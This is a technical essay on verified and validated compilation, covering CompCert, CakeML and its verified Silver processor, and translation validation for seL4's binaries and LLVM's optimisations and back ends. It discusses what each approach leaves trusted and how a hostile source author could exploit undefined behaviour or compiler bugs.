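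A proof about C source code can be combined with CompCert's proof only if both use the same semantics of C. Gernot Heiser, who leads the seL4 project, says it doesn't use CompCert partly because seL4's proofs use a different logic, and nobody can be certain that the two give C the same meaning. His project prefers to check GCC's output after each compilation. Differences in semantics can matter in practice. For example, CompCert's semantics defines what happens when a signed addition overflows, whereas the C standard leaves it undefined. If a program's proof relies on CompCert's definition, the standard still allows GCC to compile the program into code that behaves incorrectly.

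Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of CompCert in Rocq's own programming language. An extraction tool translates this code into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the executable. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that made CompCert generate wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé see more room for error where CompCert's extracted code calls handwritten OCaml, such as the register allocator. In Rocq, a function always returns the same result for the same argument, but an OCaml function can count its calls and return 1 the first time and 2 the second. Rocq would then accept a proof that the two results are equal, although they differ when the program runs. This would cause a miscompilation only if CompCert called the allocator twice on the same input and relied on getting the same answer, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider unlikely.

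Rocq, the proof checker used for CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally prove a false theorem about a compiler without noticing. They also assume that CompCert's designers wouldn't exploit such a bug on purpose. That assumption is reasonable, but a user couldn't make it about a verified compiler from an unknown author.

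The verified part of CompCert ends with a model of assembly, a data structure that describes the instructions. Unverified code then expands compound instructions, such as one that copies a block of memory, and prints the result as text. Most of the bugs were in this unverified code. One bug in the memory copy affected four processor families, and the assembler and linker processed the wrong code without reporting an error.

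Several compound instructions also overwrote registers that their formal description listed as untouched. This did no harm because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them, with a complete proof, and the compiler would still have produced wrong code.

**Memory and outside code.** In the model, a request for memory always succeeds. A proved optimisation could therefore, in theory, delete a program's check for a failed request, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that does this. Library functions also have to follow the calling conventions that CompCert expects, and no proof shows that they do.

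Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academic work concentrates on extraction and axioms, where they found no bugs. They recommend systematically testing the printing code and checking CompCert's description of assembly against real processors. The bugs they list support giving these checks priority.

### From assembly to the linked binary

CompCert passes its assembly text to an ordinary assembler, which encodes the instructions as bytes, and then to a linker, which joins the pieces into one file. Neither tool has been proved correct. CakeML, a verified compiler for another language, generates the machine code itself. CompCert's theorem covers a program in several source files if CompCert compiles all of them. CompCert's output can be linked with libraries compiled by GCC, but according to CompCert's website, the formal guarantee doesn't cover the combination. *CompCertM*, by Song, Cho and colleagues,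 extends the proof to programs that mix C with handwritten assembly.

AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that examines the finished binary of a program compiled with CompCert. It disassembles each function and compares it with CompCert's internal description, instruction by instruction, including operands and the addresses that names refer to. It also compares the size, alignment and initial contents of global variables. If CompCert had printed an instruction under the wrong name, Valex would find a mismatch.

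AbsInt's *Valex for ARM* also lists the tool's limits. The binary must contain all its libraries, and the linker must not optimise. Valex skips assembly code embedded in the C source, so a malicious assembler could replace those instructions unnoticed. It gives no warning about extra code that follows a function's return. Valex is therefore better suited to finding accidental errors than to detecting an attack. AbsInt describes no proof of Valex itself, so the user has to trust it.

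### Speed and industrial use

On a range of benchmarks, CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code and about 10% slower than GCC code at the first optimisation level. It does worse on matrix calculations because CompCert lacks the more aggressive loop optimisations. The manual gives no comparison with GCC's higher levels. In Leroy's small 2009 benchmark, CompCert's code was 12% slower than code from a now very old version of GCC at the second optimisation level.

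This is fast enough for many control systems, where the alternative has often been to turn off optimisation and review the assembly by hand. AbsInt reports that the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified CompCert in 2017 for a nuclear-energy project, under the strictest category of the relevant standard. It also reports that Airbus uses CompCert for undisclosed projects in Toulouse, and that the Technical University of Munich uses it for flight control software.

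### What a hostile author can still do

Someone who writes the source but can't alter the compiler can use undefined behaviour. AbsInt gives this example:

```c
int main(void)
{
    int t[2];
    t[2] = 1;
    return 0;
}
```

The array has only the elements `t[0]` and `t[1]`, so the assignment writes past its end. If that place on the stack is unused, the program ends normally. If it holds the address to which `main` should return, execution continues at address 1, with unpredictable effects. CompCert may also delete the assignment because nothing reads the array afterwards. The theorem is true in all three cases. A hostile author would choose the position and the value so that execution continued in code that suited them.

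The defence is to prove both that the source has no undefined behaviour on any input and that its results are right. The first proof is easy for `clamp`, which does no arithmetic. For larger programs, AbsInt recommends its own analyser, Astrée, which reports every place where a runtime error might occur. Some of its reports are false alarms, but if it reports nothing, the program has no such error.

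An author can also exploit a known bug in the unproved parts. Some versions of CompCert printed the arguments of certain multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order, but only if the source called a built-in function so rarely used that ordinary users missed the bug. An author who knew about it could have supplied a program with a valid proof of its source but a binary that computed something else.

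With CompCert, the user no longer has to trust the optimisations or the translation from one intermediate language to the next. The user still has to trust that the source proof and the compiler use the same semantics for C, that the model of assembly matches the processor, and that CompCert reads the source and prints the instructions correctly. The trusted base also includes the assembler and linker (or Valex in their place), any libraries compiled with another compiler, Rocq, the extraction tool, and the OCaml compiler that built CompCert. The user's copy of CompCert must also be free of backdoors.

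## Can a theorem name the exact bytes of the program?

CompCert's theorem covers compilation only as far as a description of assembly code, and the compiler's own binary is produced by an extraction tool and an ordinary OCaml compiler. CakeML, another verified compiler, closes both gaps. It outputs a list of machine-code bytes, and its developers have used it to compile itself inside a proof checker, which gave them a theorem about the compiler's own machine code. Kanabar (2023) counted CompCert and CakeML as the only general-purpose compilers verified from end to end.

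CakeML is also the name of the language it compiles, a large subset of Standard ML. ML is a family of functional languages with automatic memory management, originally made for writing proof checkers. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues described the compiler's first version in *CakeML* (2014). It produced code only for x86-64 processors. The compiler now has six targets: x86-64, two generations of ARM, MIPS, RISC-V and Silver, a processor the project itself designed and verified.

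### From ML to bytes

*The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a compiler with 12 intermediate languages, though the compiler is now described on CakeML's website as having eight. The early passes remove modules and pattern matching. Later passes turn functions used as values into blocks of data with a pointer to code. Lists, tuples and integers of unlimited size then become machine words. The last passes assign registers, lay out the stack and encode each instruction as bytes.

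CompCert leaves the encoding of instructions as bytes to an unproved assembler. Jumps complicate this step because a longer jump can need a longer instruction, which moves the code after it and may lengthen other jump instructions. CakeML's assembler therefore repeats the calculation until nothing changes. The loop ends because jump instructions never shrink and each has a maximum length. If a jump is still too far for its instruction, the compiler reports an error.

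ML programs never free memory themselves. A garbage collector reclaims the memory used by data that the program can no longer reach. In most languages the collector is part of the runtime, like the allocator where fuzzing lean-zip exposed an overflow. CakeML's compiler adds the collector's code to each program, and the correctness theorem covers that code along with the routines for large integers.

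When the garbage collector runs, everything in memory is a machine word, so it has to distinguish pointers to data from numbers and pointers to code. CakeML uses the last bit, which is 1 for pointers to data and 0 for small integers and pointers to code. A pointer to code is the code's address, so the code must start at an even address for that bit to be 0. The compiled `clamp` is 13 bytes long, so if it starts at an even address, the assembler has to insert padding after it to keep the next function from starting at an odd one. Without the padding, the collector would treat the next function's machine code as data. The collector's proof therefore depends on the assembler placing such code at even addresses, which the developers also had to prove.

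### A theorem that contains the machine code

People usually run a verified compiler as an ordinary program and trust that the run did what the proof describes. The CakeML compiler can also run inside HOL4, the proof checker its developers used to prove it correct. There, the compiler is a mathematical function called compile, and HOL4 computes its value for a particular program by applying the definitions one after another, much as one simplifies an algebraic expression. Every step is a logical inference, so the result is a theorem stating what compile returns for that program.

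Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, follow a program that counts the words in its input. Call its source wc and its machine code wc_code, which stands for a specific list of bytes. They combine three theorems:

1. For every input, wc finishes successfully and prints the number of words that the specification requires.
2. For every source program that cannot fail, the code that compile returns behaves as the source does, unless it runs out of memory.
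3. compile(wc) = Some(wc_code), where "Some" means that compilation succeeded.

Together they give a fourth: a machine loaded with wc_code prints the right number of words or stops early for lack of memory.

This last theorem mentions neither the compiler nor the semantics of CakeML. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project’s Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, judges whether a property has fully reached the machine code by whether its theorem mentions the compiler. Leaving out the semantics matters too. With CompCert, a user has to check that the proof of the source and the proof of the compiler give C the same meaning. Here, a mistake in the definition of CakeML could make a proof harder or impossible, but it could not make the fourth theorem false. The user only has to read the specification, the machine model and the assumptions about how the program starts.

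### The exception for memory

With S ⇓ B again meaning that program S can run with behaviour B, the compiler's correctness theorem has this form for a source program S and machine code C:

compile(S) = Some(C), S cannot fail, and C is correctly installed ⟹ for every B with C ⇓ B, either S ⇓ B, or B follows some behaviour of S up to a point and then ends with an out-of-memory error.

CakeML's type checker guarantees that S cannot fail. "Correctly installed" means that the bytes and their data are in memory, certain registers hold the right addresses, and system calls behave as the model describes. To allow for an operating system that interrupts the program, the model assumes that other software may change anything outside CakeML's own memory between any two instructions.

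The exception exists because ML sets no limit on the size of a list or an integer, while a real machine has finite memory. CompCert's theorem does not cover memory use, whereas CakeML's guarantees that any output the program produced before running out of memory was correct.

This exception is still large. As Tan and colleagues point out, a compiler would satisfy the theorem even if every program it produced immediately reported a lack of memory, so users have to run programs to see that this compiler does better. The exception also hid a real fault. The compiler used to begin each program with checks that ended the program with the same error if the memory was set up wrongly. When Lööw and colleagues first ran programs on Silver, the memory layout was slightly wrong, so the checks failed, and the theorem allowed this. The checks now fall back on a valid default configuration.

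Myreen calls the exception an "irritating get-out clause" and describes a remedy, a second semantics that also measures how much memory a program needs. The developers proved that its bounds hold for the compiled code. Proving a memory limit for a program therefore rules out an early stop on a machine with enough memory, but each program needs its own proof.

### Compiling the compiler inside the logic

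For everyday use, people want a compiler they can run without HOL4. CakeML's developers produce this binary by bootstrapping, which means applying a compiler to its own source:

1. They define the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and prove it correct.
2. A tool translates the function into CakeML source code and proves, for this particular translation, that the source computes the same function. The developers add a short main program that reads the input and prints the result, and prove that it does so.
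3. HOL4 evaluates compile on this source, which gives a theorem containing the machine code of the compiler.
4. The correctness theorem, applied to that code, shows that a machine running it prints exactly what the function in the logic would return, unless memory runs out.

Step 3 isn't circular, because HOL4 does the calculation by inference, without using an earlier CakeML binary. A backdoor of the kind Ken Thompson described, which copies itself from one compiler binary into the next, therefore couldn't come from an older CakeML binary. But HOL4 is written in Standard ML, and such a backdoor could still be in the ML compiler that built it.

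Register allocation by inference was too slow for a program as large as the compiler, so the developers ran the allocator outside HOL4 and checked only its result, much as CompCert does. This added no assumptions to the resulting theorem.

The finished binary compiles a one-line program in two to three seconds on an Intel processor, but it doesn't produce a theorem about its output. Its user relies on the general theorem and on the computer having run the compiler correctly. Someone who wants a theorem containing the bytes of their own program has to compile that program inside HOL4.

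### How long it takes

In 2019, bootstrapping took about 9 hours for the translation to CakeML source and another 24 to 30 hours for the compilation inside the logic. It took this long because HOL4's kernel has no built-in arithmetic. HOL4 represents the number 5 as Bit1(Bit0(Bit1 0)), where Bit0 doubles a number and Bit1 doubles it and adds one, and even a small addition takes many separate inferences.

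*Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a function added to HOL4's kernel that converts an expression once into a more convenient form, calculates with ordinary machine arithmetic and returns the result as a theorem. With it, the time the compiler takes to compile itself fell from about 14.5 hours to 45 minutes for 64-bit x86 processors, and from about 8 hours to 40 minutes for Silver. The compiler is the largest program the project has handled this way, so these times are closer to an upper limit than to a typical time.

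The drawback is a larger kernel, which every HOL4 theorem depends on. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved the new function sound for Candle, a proof checker that has itself been verified, and then copied it into HOL4 with minor changes, but the copy has not been proved sound. HOL4's older method uses only basic inferences, so a sceptical user could spend a day repeating a compilation that way and compare the bytes.

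### Dafny and other languages

Few programmers write ML, and fewer write functions in HOL4. More use Dafny, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Amazon used it to rebuild the engine that authorises requests to its cloud services. Dafny's usual compiler translates a program into a language such as C# or Rust, whose own tools then produce the binary. Nezamabadi (2025) notes in *Baking for Dafny* that none of these steps has been proved correct, and other researchers have found soundness bugs in both the compiler and the verifier.

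In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) replaced Dafny's verifier and compiler with versions they proved correct, for a part of the language that includes loops, arrays and methods that call each other. Their verifier turns an annotated program into a list of logical conditions. They proved that if all the conditions hold, the program terminates and meets its specification. Their compiler translates the program into CakeML.

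They tried both on a standard test, the 91 function:

M(n) = n − 10 if n > 100, and M(M(n + 11)) otherwise.

For example, M(99) = M(M(110)) = M(100) = M(M(111)) = M(101) = 91, and M(n) = 91 for every n up to 100. Even termination is awkward to prove, because the outer call takes the inner call's result as its input. The proof therefore has to establish what M returns while still establishing that it returns at all.

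Nezamabadi and colleagues proved the conditions in HOL4 and obtained a theorem that the CakeML version of M returns 91 or n − 10, as specified. The theorem is stated in terms of CakeML's semantics and doesn't depend on Dafny's usual compiler or verifier. An unproved program still reads the Dafny source and could misread it, but the theorem would still be about the resulting CakeML code. One then applies CakeML's own theorem to extend the result to the bytes.

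This is still far from a replacement for Dafny. The three researchers compiled and ran 18 examples as machine code, but proved the conditions for only two, the 91 function and a method that swaps two array elements. They did those proofs by hand because the new verifier isn't connected to an automatic solver yet. It also doesn't support classes. Dafny's manual allows a new array to contain arbitrary values, whereas the new semantics fills it with a default value. A proof could rely on that default, and the same program might then misbehave when compiled with the usual tools.

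Similar compilers include PureCake for a Haskell-like language, Pancake for systems programming, and Brack, listed in CakeML's 2026 publications, for Scheme. The project has also built many small checkers that confirm the answers of solvers that have not been proved correct. CakeML's *Projects* page describes these checkers as an excellent use case. They suit the method well because they are short and other results depend on them, which makes a theorem about their bytes worth the effort.

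### A processor with a proof

On an ordinary computer, the theorem about the word counter assumes that the processor follows its semantics and that system calls behave as modelled. Lööw and colleagues proved much of this instead of assuming it for Silver, a simple 32-bit processor that finishes each instruction before it starts the next. They described Silver as a function in HOL4, and a tool translated the function into Verilog, a standard language for circuits, with a proof that the two agree. The main theorem about the processor is that, for any number of instructions executed according to the semantics, the circuit reaches the corresponding state after some number of clock cycles.

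They also wrote the system calls in Silver machine code and proved them correct, so that programs run without an operating system. Together, the theorems show that the circuit, started with wc_code and up to about 5 MB of input in its memory, eventually halts. By then it has printed the beginning of the correct output, and all of it if the exit code is zero. A user can therefore tell from the exit code whether the exception for memory applied.

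When Lööw and colleagues tried to prove that Silver meets the conditions for a correctly installed program, they found that the conditions on pointer alignment contradicted each other. No machine could have satisfied them, so the published theorem about the compiler, read literally, guaranteed nothing. Its proof in HOL4 was still valid because anything follows from contradictory assumptions, just as Lean would accept any conclusion about a whole number x with 3^x = 5. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody had noticed it until someone tried to use the assumptions on a concrete machine.

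Silver runs on a programmable chip, where compiling the one-line program takes about four hours. The user also has to trust the chip and its memory, the commercial software that configures the chip from the Verilog code, and a Python script that runs on a separate Linux processor, loads the program and handles its output. Lööw later built a verified compiler from Verilog to a netlist, a list of the chip's components and their connections, which leaves less unproved.

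### Between the list of bytes and the file

For ordinary processors, the theorem contains the program's machine code but not the whole file that the user runs. CakeML prints the bytes as text into an assembly file, below a short handwritten wrapper that reserves memory, sets the registers and connects the system calls. An ordinary assembler and linker turn the assembly file into an executable. Tan and colleagues did not formalise linking, so no theorem covers the whole executable, and none can give its digest. A user can still search the executable for the bytes in the theorem, because the assembler only has to copy them.

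A hostile supplier could leave those bytes intact and change the wrapper so that it never jumps to them, or add a system call that overwrites CakeML's memory. The theorem would still be true, but its assumptions would no longer hold for the file. The user therefore has to read or trust the wrapper and the code for system calls. The user also has to trust the linker, the operating system that loads the file, the processor and its formal description, HOL4, and the ML compiler that built HOL4. Someone also has to check that the specification is right and that a real machine can satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

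## Can one compilation be checked when the compiler is not trusted?

Most developers compile with GCC or an LLVM-based compiler, which nobody has proved correct. They can still get a guarantee about a particular binary by checking, after each compilation, that it refines its source. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed this in 1998 and called it translation validation. They tried it on one program that a compiler had translated into C from Signal, a language for control systems. Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* that the 1998 validator was tailored to the shape of that compiler's output. In 2000, George Necula applied the idea to GCC, one optimisation pass at a time.

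Pnueli and his colleagues recommended splitting a validator into a search, which may use any method to find a proof, and a checker, which confirms the proof. Only the checker has to be correct. CompCert handles register allocation the same way, but its developers built the check into the compiler. Translation validation can work from outside a compiler whose developers know nothing about it.

### From GCC's output to a theorem about seL4

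The best-known use is on the operating-system kernel seL4, whose original proof covers about 9,500 lines of C. In 2013, *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein) extended that proof to the 11,736 machine instructions that an unmodified GCC 4.5.1 produced for an ARM processor.

A small function is enough to follow their method. It adds up n copies of k:

```c
unsigned int times(unsigned int k, unsigned int n) {
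    unsigned int s = 0, i = 0;
    while (i != n) {
        s = s + k;
        i = i + 1;
    }
    return s;
}
```

A compiler could translate it as follows. By convention, k arrives in register r0 and n in r1, and the result leaves in r0.

```
      mov  r2, #0        r2 = 0
loop: cmp  r1, #0        compare r1 with 0
      beq  end           if they are equal, leave the loop
      add  r2, r2, r0    r2 = r2 + r0
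      sub  r1, r1, #1    r1 = r1 - 1
      b    loop          go round again
end:  mov  r0, r2        put the result in r0
      bx   lr            return
```

The compiler has dropped the variable i and counts n down to zero instead, so a line-by-line comparison would fail.

The original seL4 proof is about a model of the C source that an existing tool had produced in the proof checker Isabelle. Sewell and colleagues compare the same model with the binary, and the comparison would fail if the model differed from GCC's interpretation of the source. It therefore no longer matters whether the tool translated the C correctly or whether its semantics agrees with the C standard.

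The model also contains guards, which are conditions that exclude undefined behaviour. For example, if `times` used signed integers, a guard would require that s + k doesn't overflow. The original proof established that seL4 never violates a guard, so the validation can assume that every guard holds.

**Decompilation into logic.** On the other side, a tool called a decompiler reads the machine code and produces a mathematical function. For each instruction, it derives a theorem about the instruction's effect from a formal semantics of ARM processors, which researchers at Cambridge had tested extensively against real chips. It then combines these theorems along each path through the code and turns loops into recursion. For `times` the result would be

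times(r0, r1) = loop(r0, r1, 0), where

loop(r0, r1, r2) = r2 if r1 = 0, and loop(r0, r1 − 1, r2 + r0) otherwise.

All arithmetic here is modulo 2^32, as on the processor. The decompiler also proves in HOL4 that if the processor runs the actual bytes from the first instruction with k in r0 and n in r1, it reaches the return address with times(k, n) in r0. A bug in the decompiler can therefore make it fail, but can't make it prove this theorem for a wrong function.

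Local variables were difficult to handle because in the C model they are named values, but a compiler that runs out of registers keeps some of them on the stack, which is part of memory. Sewell and colleagues modified the decompiler to recognise stack accesses and treat the stack as separate from the rest of memory. This works because seL4's source never takes the address of a local variable.

**A common form.** Both sides then become graphs in the same simple language, whose nodes assign values, choose between two branches or call functions.

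| | Source graph | Binary graph |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s := 0, i := 0 | r2 := 0 |
| Loop head | If i = n, return s | If r1 = 0, return r2 |
| Loop body | s := s + k, i := i + 1, back to the head | r2 := r2 + r0, r1 := r1 − 1, back to the head |

**Matching the loops.** The number of rounds depends on n, so nobody can compare the two graphs by listing all paths. Instead, the search looks for one point in each loop that the programs visit in step, and for a relation between their variables at each visit. Here the two loop heads will do. At visit number v, the relation is

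s = r2, k = r0, i = v − 1 and r1 = n − (v − 1).

The proof is by induction on v. At the first visit, s and r2 are both 0, i is 0 and r1 is n, so the relation holds. Suppose it holds at visit v. If the binary runs the loop body again, r1 is not 0, so i is not n, and the source runs its loop body too. Both add k to their sums, i rises by one and r1 falls by one, so the relation holds at visit v + 1. If the binary leaves the loop instead, r1 is 0, so i equals n, and the source leaves too. Both then return the same sum.

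Each of these steps becomes a question for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula about numbers, bits and arrays. The question is always whether any values satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. If the solver establishes that none do, the step is proved. The checker gives the solver Z3 two seconds to answer each question and, if Z3 has no answer, tries a second solver called SONOLAR.

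If a loop runs a small fixed number of times, the compiler may write the rounds out one after another, leaving no loop to match. For a loop with four rounds, the checker uses the solver to confirm that the loop's body cannot run a fifth time, then compares the finite paths directly.

The search finds the relations mostly by trial. For 33 of the 43 loops in seL4, the first plausible candidate worked, but one loop took 84 attempts. Sometimes no relation exists. For example, a compiler could replace the whole loop in `times` with the single multiplication k·n. The binary would be correct, but validation would fail because the binary would have no loop head to pair with the one in the source.

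### What the proof covered in 2013

Sewell and colleagues compared the programs function by function, at two of GCC's optimisation levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not completed because of hardware operations or nested loops | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Decompilation took another six to eight hours. The functions proved at level 1 include every C function that the original proof covers. Twenty-one of the other 26 access the hardware directly, and the original proof leaves them out too. The assembly routines are missing for the same reason.

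At GCC's optimization level 2, most of the 18 failures came from loops that GCC restructured, for instance by moving a calculation out of the loop. GCC also copied hardware operations into many more functions, so those functions could not be checked. System calls were 15–20% slower at level 1 than at level 2.

Sewell and colleagues found no bug in GCC, but they found assumptions that the original proof had not covered. A C compiler may assume that a program never uses the same address for two incompatible types, and GCC's optimisations rely on this. The seL4 proof hadn't established that the kernel meets this condition, so the researchers had to strengthen the guards. They also made small changes to the kernel's source, such as specifying the size of some types whose size C leaves to the compiler. Those changes were easy because they worked with the kernel's developers, but a user who validates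 someone else's program may not be able to change its source.

### Which seL4 binaries have a proof now

In 2021, the project extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V processors, making RISC-V the first 64-bit architecture with an operating-system kernel proved down to the binary. The announcement, microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), describes scale as the main obstacle, because the number of states a solver must consider grows exponentially with the word size.

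Binary verification of seL4 currently covers less than that announcement suggests. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness for only one of its nine configurations, the 32-bit ARM version for the Sabre Lite board, without floating-point or hypervisor support. For RISC-V, it lists proofs about the C code but not about the binary, and doesn't explain why.

The validator has not kept up with changes in seL4 and GCC, as Spinale (2025) explained in *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story* at the seL4 Summit in September 2025. Spinale is rewriting it. At the time, the part that checks proofs was complete, but the part that searches for them was not, and support for optimisation level 2 and 64-bit ARM was still a goal. seL4 therefore has no proof about its binary on 64-bit ARM, the architecture used in most phones, although the seL4 Foundation has announced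 that the proofs about the C code for that architecture now cover correctness, integrity and confidentiality.

This makes it easy to run an unproved kernel by accident. If a user downloads the source for the Sabre Lite configuration and changes the optimisation level from 1 to 2, the proof about the C code is still valid, because the code hasn't changed. But GCC now produces different instructions, which no theorem covers. A new version of GCC has the same effect. It can also break the validator, whose method for recognising the stack needed adjusting each time Sewell and colleagues changed GCC versions.

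Changing the configuration can make even the original proof inapplicable, because build options decide which parts of the source the compiler sees, and a different option can produce a different C program. For example, seL4 has an option for real-time systems that run critical and less critical tasks side by side. A user who turns it on today gets a kernel that is still called seL4 but whose C code has not been proved correct. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gives the third quarter of 2027 as the expected date for that proof.

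The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified C code since 2009, but developers have found defects in unverified configurations, including the multicore version. Even in verified configurations, they have found small defects in the proofs' assumptions, including those about the compiler. A cautious user would therefore ask for a validation run on the exact binary they intend to install.

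### Alive2 and the optimisations in LLVM

LLVM is the basis of the standard compilers for Rust and Swift and of Clang, a widely used C compiler. It translates programs into an intermediate language, LLVM IR, optimises them in that form, and then passes them to the back end for the target processor. The most widely used validator for LLVM is Alive2, which compares a function before and after optimisation. In one of its standard examples, the optimisation replaces a division by 8192 with a right shift by 13 bits, which is correct for unsigned numbers because 8192 = 2^13.

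Alive2 turns both versions of the function into one large formula and uses Z3 to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one didn't allow. The slides *a decade verifying llvm* list three possible outcomes: the optimisation is correct, it is incorrect and Alive2 gives an example, or the check times out. Alive2 found more than 100 miscompilation bugs just by checking the optimisations in LLVM's own test suite, where the people who wrote the tests had thought the expected results were right.

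Alive2 unrolls each loop up to a set bound and ignores later rounds, rather than looking for relations between loops. With a bound of eight rounds, it could confirm an optimisation of `times` for small n, but it would miss a fault that appeared only in the hundredth round. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), who built Alive2, accepted such limits to make it fully automatic, and they aim for no false alarms. That choice is sensible for finding accidental bugs, but the bound is a serious weakness if someone has tampered with the compiler, because the attacker can place the fault beyond it.

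### Checking LLVM's machine code

LLVM's back ends contain about a million lines of C++ and do a lot of optimisation of their own. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes arm-tv, a validator for the 64-bit ARM back end. It translates the machine code back into LLVM IR, simplifies that IR with LLVM's own optimiser, and uses Alive2 to check that the simplified code refines the original function.

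Between 2022 and 2025, arm-tv found 45 previously unknown miscompilation bugs, of which LLVM's developers have fixed 39. One bug affected a function that replaces one of 16 bytes in memory, at a position the caller chooses. LLVM compiled it into an instruction that adds the position to the address of the first byte and stores the new byte there. This is correct for positions 0 to 15. For larger positions, LLVM's rules allow the 16 bytes to hold anything afterward, but the instruction wrote to unrelated memory beyond them. An attacker who controlled the position could have exploited this bug. Ordinary tests would probably have missed it, because they compare results on particular inputs and someone would have had to notice the damage elsewhere in memory.

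*Translation validation for LLVM's RISC-V Backend* (Briles and Regehr, 2025) extends the approach to RISC-V and gives an example of a miscompilation. The source program counts the zeros at the end of a binary number x, and must return 0 if x is 0. For 8-bit numbers, LLVM sets an extra ninth bit, so that the count for x = 0 is 8, and then keeps only the last three bits of the count by taking its bitwise AND with 7. This turns 8 (1000 in binary) into 0 and leaves counts from 0 to 7 unchanged. For 7-bit numbers, LLVM used the same method with 6 in place of 7. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the AND clears the last bit of every count. For x = 2, the compiled code returned 0 instead of 1.

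They found only one miscompilation specific to RISC-V. Their explanation is that arm-tv had probably already caught the easier bugs in code that the back ends share.

These tools are better at finding bugs than at certifying programs. Berger and colleagues ran arm-tv on 87,738 functions from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of real programs, with a limit of ten minutes of processor time for each. They found no miscompilation there, but 40% of the runs timed out. On LLVM's own test functions, which are mostly small, 3.1% did. Arm-tv doesn't support unbounded loops, concurrency or assembly code embedded in the source. It also relies on LLVM's optimiser to simplify the code it checks, so its users still have to trust a large part of LLVM. Berger and colleagues say they would have built arm-tv inside a proof assistant if they had wanted to verify the tool itself.

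The clean result on SPEC suggests that ordinary programs rarely trigger the remaining bugs. But an untrusted author can trigger them deliberately, and AI can help find them. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) puts the cost of an afternoon's search for miscompilations with AI at $10,000. Days later, after a new model had appeared, Lebar estimated that the cost per bug of medium or high severity had fallen to perhaps a fifth, with a very wide margin of error. An author could exploit a bug in LLVM just as they could exploit one in CompCert's unproved parts. Validating the particular binary protects the user from such an exploit, if the validator can handle the code.

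### Proofs from a language model in place of a solver

Solvers do poorly on some arithmetic that a person would find easy. For unsigned 32-bit numbers, dividing x by y, dropping the remainder and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Alive2 failed to confirm this within two hours, because Z3 breaks multiplication and division into operations on individual bits and no longer uses the algebraic relationship between them.

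In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the same fact in under six minutes. Their system, Trivet, first uses an ordinary program to generate the refinement theorem in Lean and prove the routine cases, such as those where the source has undefined behaviour. A language model then fills in the remaining gaps, and Lean's kernel checks the whole proof. Trivet rejects any proof that changes the theorem, adds axioms or leaves a step unproved, so the user doesn't have to trust the model.

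Trivet gave a verdict on 147 of 148 optimisations, half of them correct and half faulty. Some of its proofs hold for numbers of any width, which Alive2 can't express. Others cover loops with any number of rounds. In one example, the source divides n by a, then divides the result x by b through repeated subtraction, counting the subtractions in q. The optimised version computes n / (a·b) directly. Writing ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, the proof shows that at every round

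q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a·b)⌋.

Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one. When x is smaller than b, ⌊x / b⌋ is 0 and q is the answer. The optimised version has no loop, so the method used for seL4 would have had nothing to match.

So far Trivet handles only integer instructions, without memory or floating-point numbers, and only loops that the optimiser removes entirely. It is also slow on easy cases, taking about eight minutes on average for optimisations that Alive2 confirmed in less than a second. It would make sense to try a solver first and use the language model only for cases the solver can't settle.

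### Proving a compiler once or checking every build

Developers need to prove a compiler such as CompCert correct only once, because the proof covers every later compilation. But users of such a compiler accept slower code. Gernot Heiser, replying to comments on the 2021 announcement, wrote that CompCert is much worse than GCC at optimising systems code and that industry prefers GCC.

Translation validation lets developers keep their compiler, but someone has to run the validator on every binary that needs a guarantee and maintain it as the compiler changes. Running it on seL4 took most of a working day in 2013. A validator can also fail on correct code, as it did for some functions at optimisation level 2. The developers then have to lower the optimisation level, rewrite the source or improve the validator, which may delay a release. With a verified compiler, such a failure can't happen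 after a successful compilation.

Validation has been practical for a small kernel that changes slowly, though the state of seL4's tools shows how quickly the result lapses without continuous funding. Neither LLVM's validators nor seL4's can yet cover everything in large programs compiled at high optimisation levels.

Where validation succeeds, as for the Sabre Lite kernel, the user no longer has to trust GCC, its linker or the translation of C into Isabelle. The user still has to trust the ARM semantics, Isabelle, HOL4, the SMT solvers, and the program that translates the graphs into queries for those solvers. In 2013, the program that converted the decompiled functions into graphs was also unproved, but Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*, a later summary by the group behind the toolchain, describes that step as proved. The proof does not cover the assembly routines,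 hardware access, boot code or the loading of the file into memory. A supplier could hide a flaw in any of these, or deliver a different binary from the one that passed validation.

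## Can a property be proved directly of machine code?

Translation validation needs a source program to compare the binary with. A proof can also start from the bytes alone, without the compiler or the semantics of the source language. In July 2023, attackers exploited a bug in the Vyper compiler to drain assets worth tens of millions of dollars from several pools of the cryptocurrency exchange Curve. The source code gave all functions that move money one shared lock, so that none could start while another was running, but three versions of the compiler gave each function its own lock. Baek (2026) points out in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* that anyone who had verified the source and trusted the compiler would have concluded that the lock worked.

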